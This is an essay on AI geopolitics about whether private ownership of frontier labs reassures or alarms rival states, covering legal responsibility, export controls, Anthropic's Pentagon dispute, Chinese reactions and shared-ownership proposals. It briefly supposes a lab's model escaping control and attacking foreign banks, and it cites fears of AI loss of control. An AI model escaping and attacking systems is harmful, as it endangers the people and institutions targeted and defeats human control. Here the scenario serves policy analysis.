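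Paying or licensing a company is not enough to make a state responsible for what the company does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and paid the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for abuses they committed in operations it had not controlled. In 1980, by contrast, the court held Iran responsible for the militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran, because Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and kept it going.

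Suppose an American lab's model escapes and attacks Chinese banks. Legally, the attack is an act of the United States if the Pentagon told the lab to carry it out, but not if it was an accident. If soldiers use a lab's model themselves, their government is responsible for the result, no matter how much of the analysis it bought from a contractor.

A government can also be at fault for doing nothing. In 1949 the same court held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. If Washington knew that a model was likely to escape and did nothing, China could make a similar complaint. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the labs would make accidents less likely, but would also make it harder for Washington to say it hadn't known.

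### Would private ownership reassure a rival?

A company that sells to the whole world has some reason not to help one country dominate the rest, because it would lose customers and foreign investors. It might prefer selling its AI abroad to giving its home government a weapon. But that government can restrict whom the company sells to. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic cut off every customer and restored access only after the department lifted the restrictions. A French bank that relied on Claude would have depended on the US government for its access.

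Commercial aims can also push a company towards the work that rivals fear. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's public share offering document, concludes that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or having its AI improve itself, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. A company can therefore race towards automated research without wanting to dominate anyone. The profit motive also does not protect foreigners from accidents. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the same filing warns investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

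A rival could hope that the company would refuse to share its advantage with its own government. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic sued after President Trump barred it from federal contracts and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk".

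Later events are less reassuring for a rival. Despite the ban, the National Security Agency was still allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos model and was testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September, but within a month it told them they could ignore the order for now. The dispute shows that a lab can set terms and suffer for it, but not that it can keep a valuable capability from its host government. That government has other suppliers, so it needs only one of the leading labs to agree.

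A foreign government might try to bargain with the company directly, offering access to its market in return for limits on military work. But companies change their policies. Buzatu notes that OpenAI deleted its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and that Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Even if a company meant to keep its word, a new law or an emergency order could prevent it.

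### Why it might alarm one

A private lab might frighten a rival state more than a government lab would. The leading labs can't reliably keep out state hackers, so a rival has to worry about what third countries or criminals might steal, as well as what the US government might do. A military lab would probably be better guarded and make slower progress.

It is also unclear whom the rival should talk to. The lab's chief executive knows how far the research has got but can't make promises on behalf of the United States, and the president, who can, may not know. The planned alert channel between Washington and Beijing connects governments, so news of an accident would have to go from the lab to Washington and then to Beijing. If each step took six hours, including time for officials to agree on what to say, Beijing could spend half a day deciding whether it was under attack. The United States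 and Russia have had a hotline since 1963 and have used it in crises, but the labs have no comparable practice in dealing with a hostile foreign government.

Finally, the host government could take over the project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists powers that the US government already has over defence contractors. It can make them accept and prioritise its orders, station officials in their factories and restrict what foreign staff may see. Even a rival that trusted a lab completely would therefore have to consider what the next president might order it to do.

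A private lab gives a worried rival one small advantage, because a sudden takeover by Washington would be a conspicuous warning, whereas a secret government project might give none. But the rival might conclude from the warning that this was its last chance to attack. Washington could also gain effective control through contracts and embedded officials, without a seizure that foreigners would notice.

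### Do rivals believe in the distinction?

Chinese officials have mostly directed their complaints at the American government rather than the labs, but have treated the two as closely connected. On March 3, 2026, China's Foreign Ministry responded to reports that the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies to search China's power grids for weaknesses. The ministry called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

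Eight days later, a reporter asked the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang said that China opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", TRT World (2026) reported. He also warned that unrestricted military use could lead to a loss of control like that in *The Terminator*, according to the transcript in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. He thus expressed both of the fears that could drive a rival to act, and he treated the companies' technology as something the American military might take.

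Chinese commentators closely followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. One, translated by ChinaTalk, predicted that idealists like Anthropic were "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power". On this view, the company can't stay independent even if it sincerely wants to. This is more subtle than seeing the company as an arm of the state, but a planner in Beijing would reach nearly the same conclusion from either view.

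A company that lobbies its government to hold a country back will also find it hard to convince that country that it is only a business. In September, China's Foreign Ministry publicly rebuked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, for urging Washington to curb China's AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Vladimir Putin drew no distinction between companies and states when he told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that he wouldn't want anyone to have a monopoly. He said this long before any lab was near such a position.

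Government spending is better evidence of what leaders believe than official statements, which are partly propaganda. By January 2026 more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 projects to build AI that didn't depend on foreigners, according to figures Kurosaki cites. Many of those countries are friendly to the United States and could buy AI from its companies. They would have less reason to build their own if they thought private ownership protected them from Washington.

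China also has its own reasons to doubt the distinction between a private company and the state. A 2017 Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese officials used to that system may assume that American companies have similar duties, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would not have changed their minds. American officials likewise assume that DeepSeek and Moonshot have such duties to the Chinese state.

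### Letting rivals own part of the company

If a rival state fears it will get nothing from the lab's success, the lab could sell it shares. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that people and governments everywhere should be able to invest in the companies that develop AGI. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could buy shares up to a high limit, perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government would still regulate the company, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or make foreigners sell their shares. Some of the company's data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promises.

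Bostrom thinks foreign owners would share in the company's success and have some say in how it used its AI. He hopes rivals would then invest in the project instead of racing against it or "resorting to desperate acts of sabotage". Rich and powerful people in each country would also lose money if their government attacked the company. He argues that property law is older and more reliable than any institution governments could invent for AI in a hurry. If the United States nationalised the project, it would shut out about 96% of the world's population.

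Tan's model of the AI race gives a rough idea of how much shared ownership could help. In the earlier example, where the loser got nothing, a state raced if the AI was worth more than 20. If each of two countries owned a fifth of the other's leading lab, and all the AI's value went to shareholders, that threshold would rise to about 33. Each country would have less reason to race, but would still do so for a large enough prize.

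Much of the value would not go to shareholders, though. A share entitles its owner to part of the company's profits, but not to any of the military power a government would have with a decisive strategic advantage. A Chinese fund could own a fifth of the lab, and the host government could still use the lab's AI against China. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably keep their own projects. He claims only that owning shares might make those projects somewhat less urgent, and that a secret national project would give rivals even more reason to race.

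The shares might also become worthless just when the rival needed them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would have to expect them to freeze its shares too in a crisis over AI. It might make up for the lost money by seizing data centres on its own territory, but American labs are unlikely to put their best chips in China.

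### What Anthropic's shares would give a foreign owner

Bostrom calls his proposal "basically the status quo", since investors abroad can already buy into many AI companies. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 is a good test of this. It describes five classes of shares, of which the public can buy one, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

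| Class | Who holds it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | A share of the company's value, and together no more than 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | One share with 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything, and no claim on the company's value |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | A share of the company's value, and almost no votes |
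| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects most of the board, and no claim on the company's value |

The fifth, Class E, is also not for sale to the public.

A foreign government that bought a fifth of the Class A shares would have about 10% of the votes and could not win a vote unless the founders agreed with it. According to the filing, Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share. Its votes are then divided in the same proportion as those of the public's shares, so a large foreign holder could affect the result.

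Foreigners would therefore get the financial stake Bostrom describes but not the influence. His own example has the same weakness, because some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If only one share in 100 carried 1,000 votes, the owners of those shares would have 91% of the total. He says both money and votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders have little reason to give up control.

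A financial stake would also be hard to buy. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) puts the company's target value at $1.4 trillion, so a fifth would cost $280 billion. An American committee that reviews foreign investment could block a large purchase by China. Since April 2025, as Zhou explains, an American rule has also limited the sensitive data that companies may give investors in China, so even a shareholder might learn little.

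The structure may also make the company easier for the host to seize. Whoever held both the F share and the T share could choose the whole board and decide nearly every vote. The government must pay fair compensation for property it takes, but these two shares carry no claim on the company's value. Porcaro suggests that Washington might take only these two shares, for far less than $1.4 trillion. Bostrom, by contrast, wants a company that its host would find slow and expensive to take over.

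Porcaro admits that the idea is untested. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and judges might object. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. That precedent should reassure a rival somewhat, but a court takes weeks to decide, and Congress could give a president that authority. To a foreign government judging how independent Anthropic is, the two shares would matter at least as much as anything its founders say.

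### A host that is afraid to interfere

Private development may also make the host slower to respond to a rival's demands. If the government ran the project, officials would have to keep asking for money, which would give opponents regular chances to stop it. A private lab carries on unless the government intervenes. MIRI suggests that this could lead officials to let their companies pursue superintelligence, for fear that any intervention would spoil the country's chance of winning.

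A rival that wants any lab halted has to threaten the host state with more damage than the halt itself would do. If the lab is private, officials also have their own careers to consider. They will get the blame if they halt a successful company and China wins, but they can blame the company if they leave it alone and something goes wrong. The rival might therefore need to make a much bigger threat.

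The rival may see the same inaction as a sign that Washington wants the lab to succeed, since Washington could stop the lab and doesn't, even if Washington believes it has made no decision. Amodei's proposed law would reduce this ambiguity by requiring officials to decide whether to block a risky training run. A foreign government would then know whom to press and when. But if officials let the run go ahead, that government would have more reason to treat it as Washington's own project.
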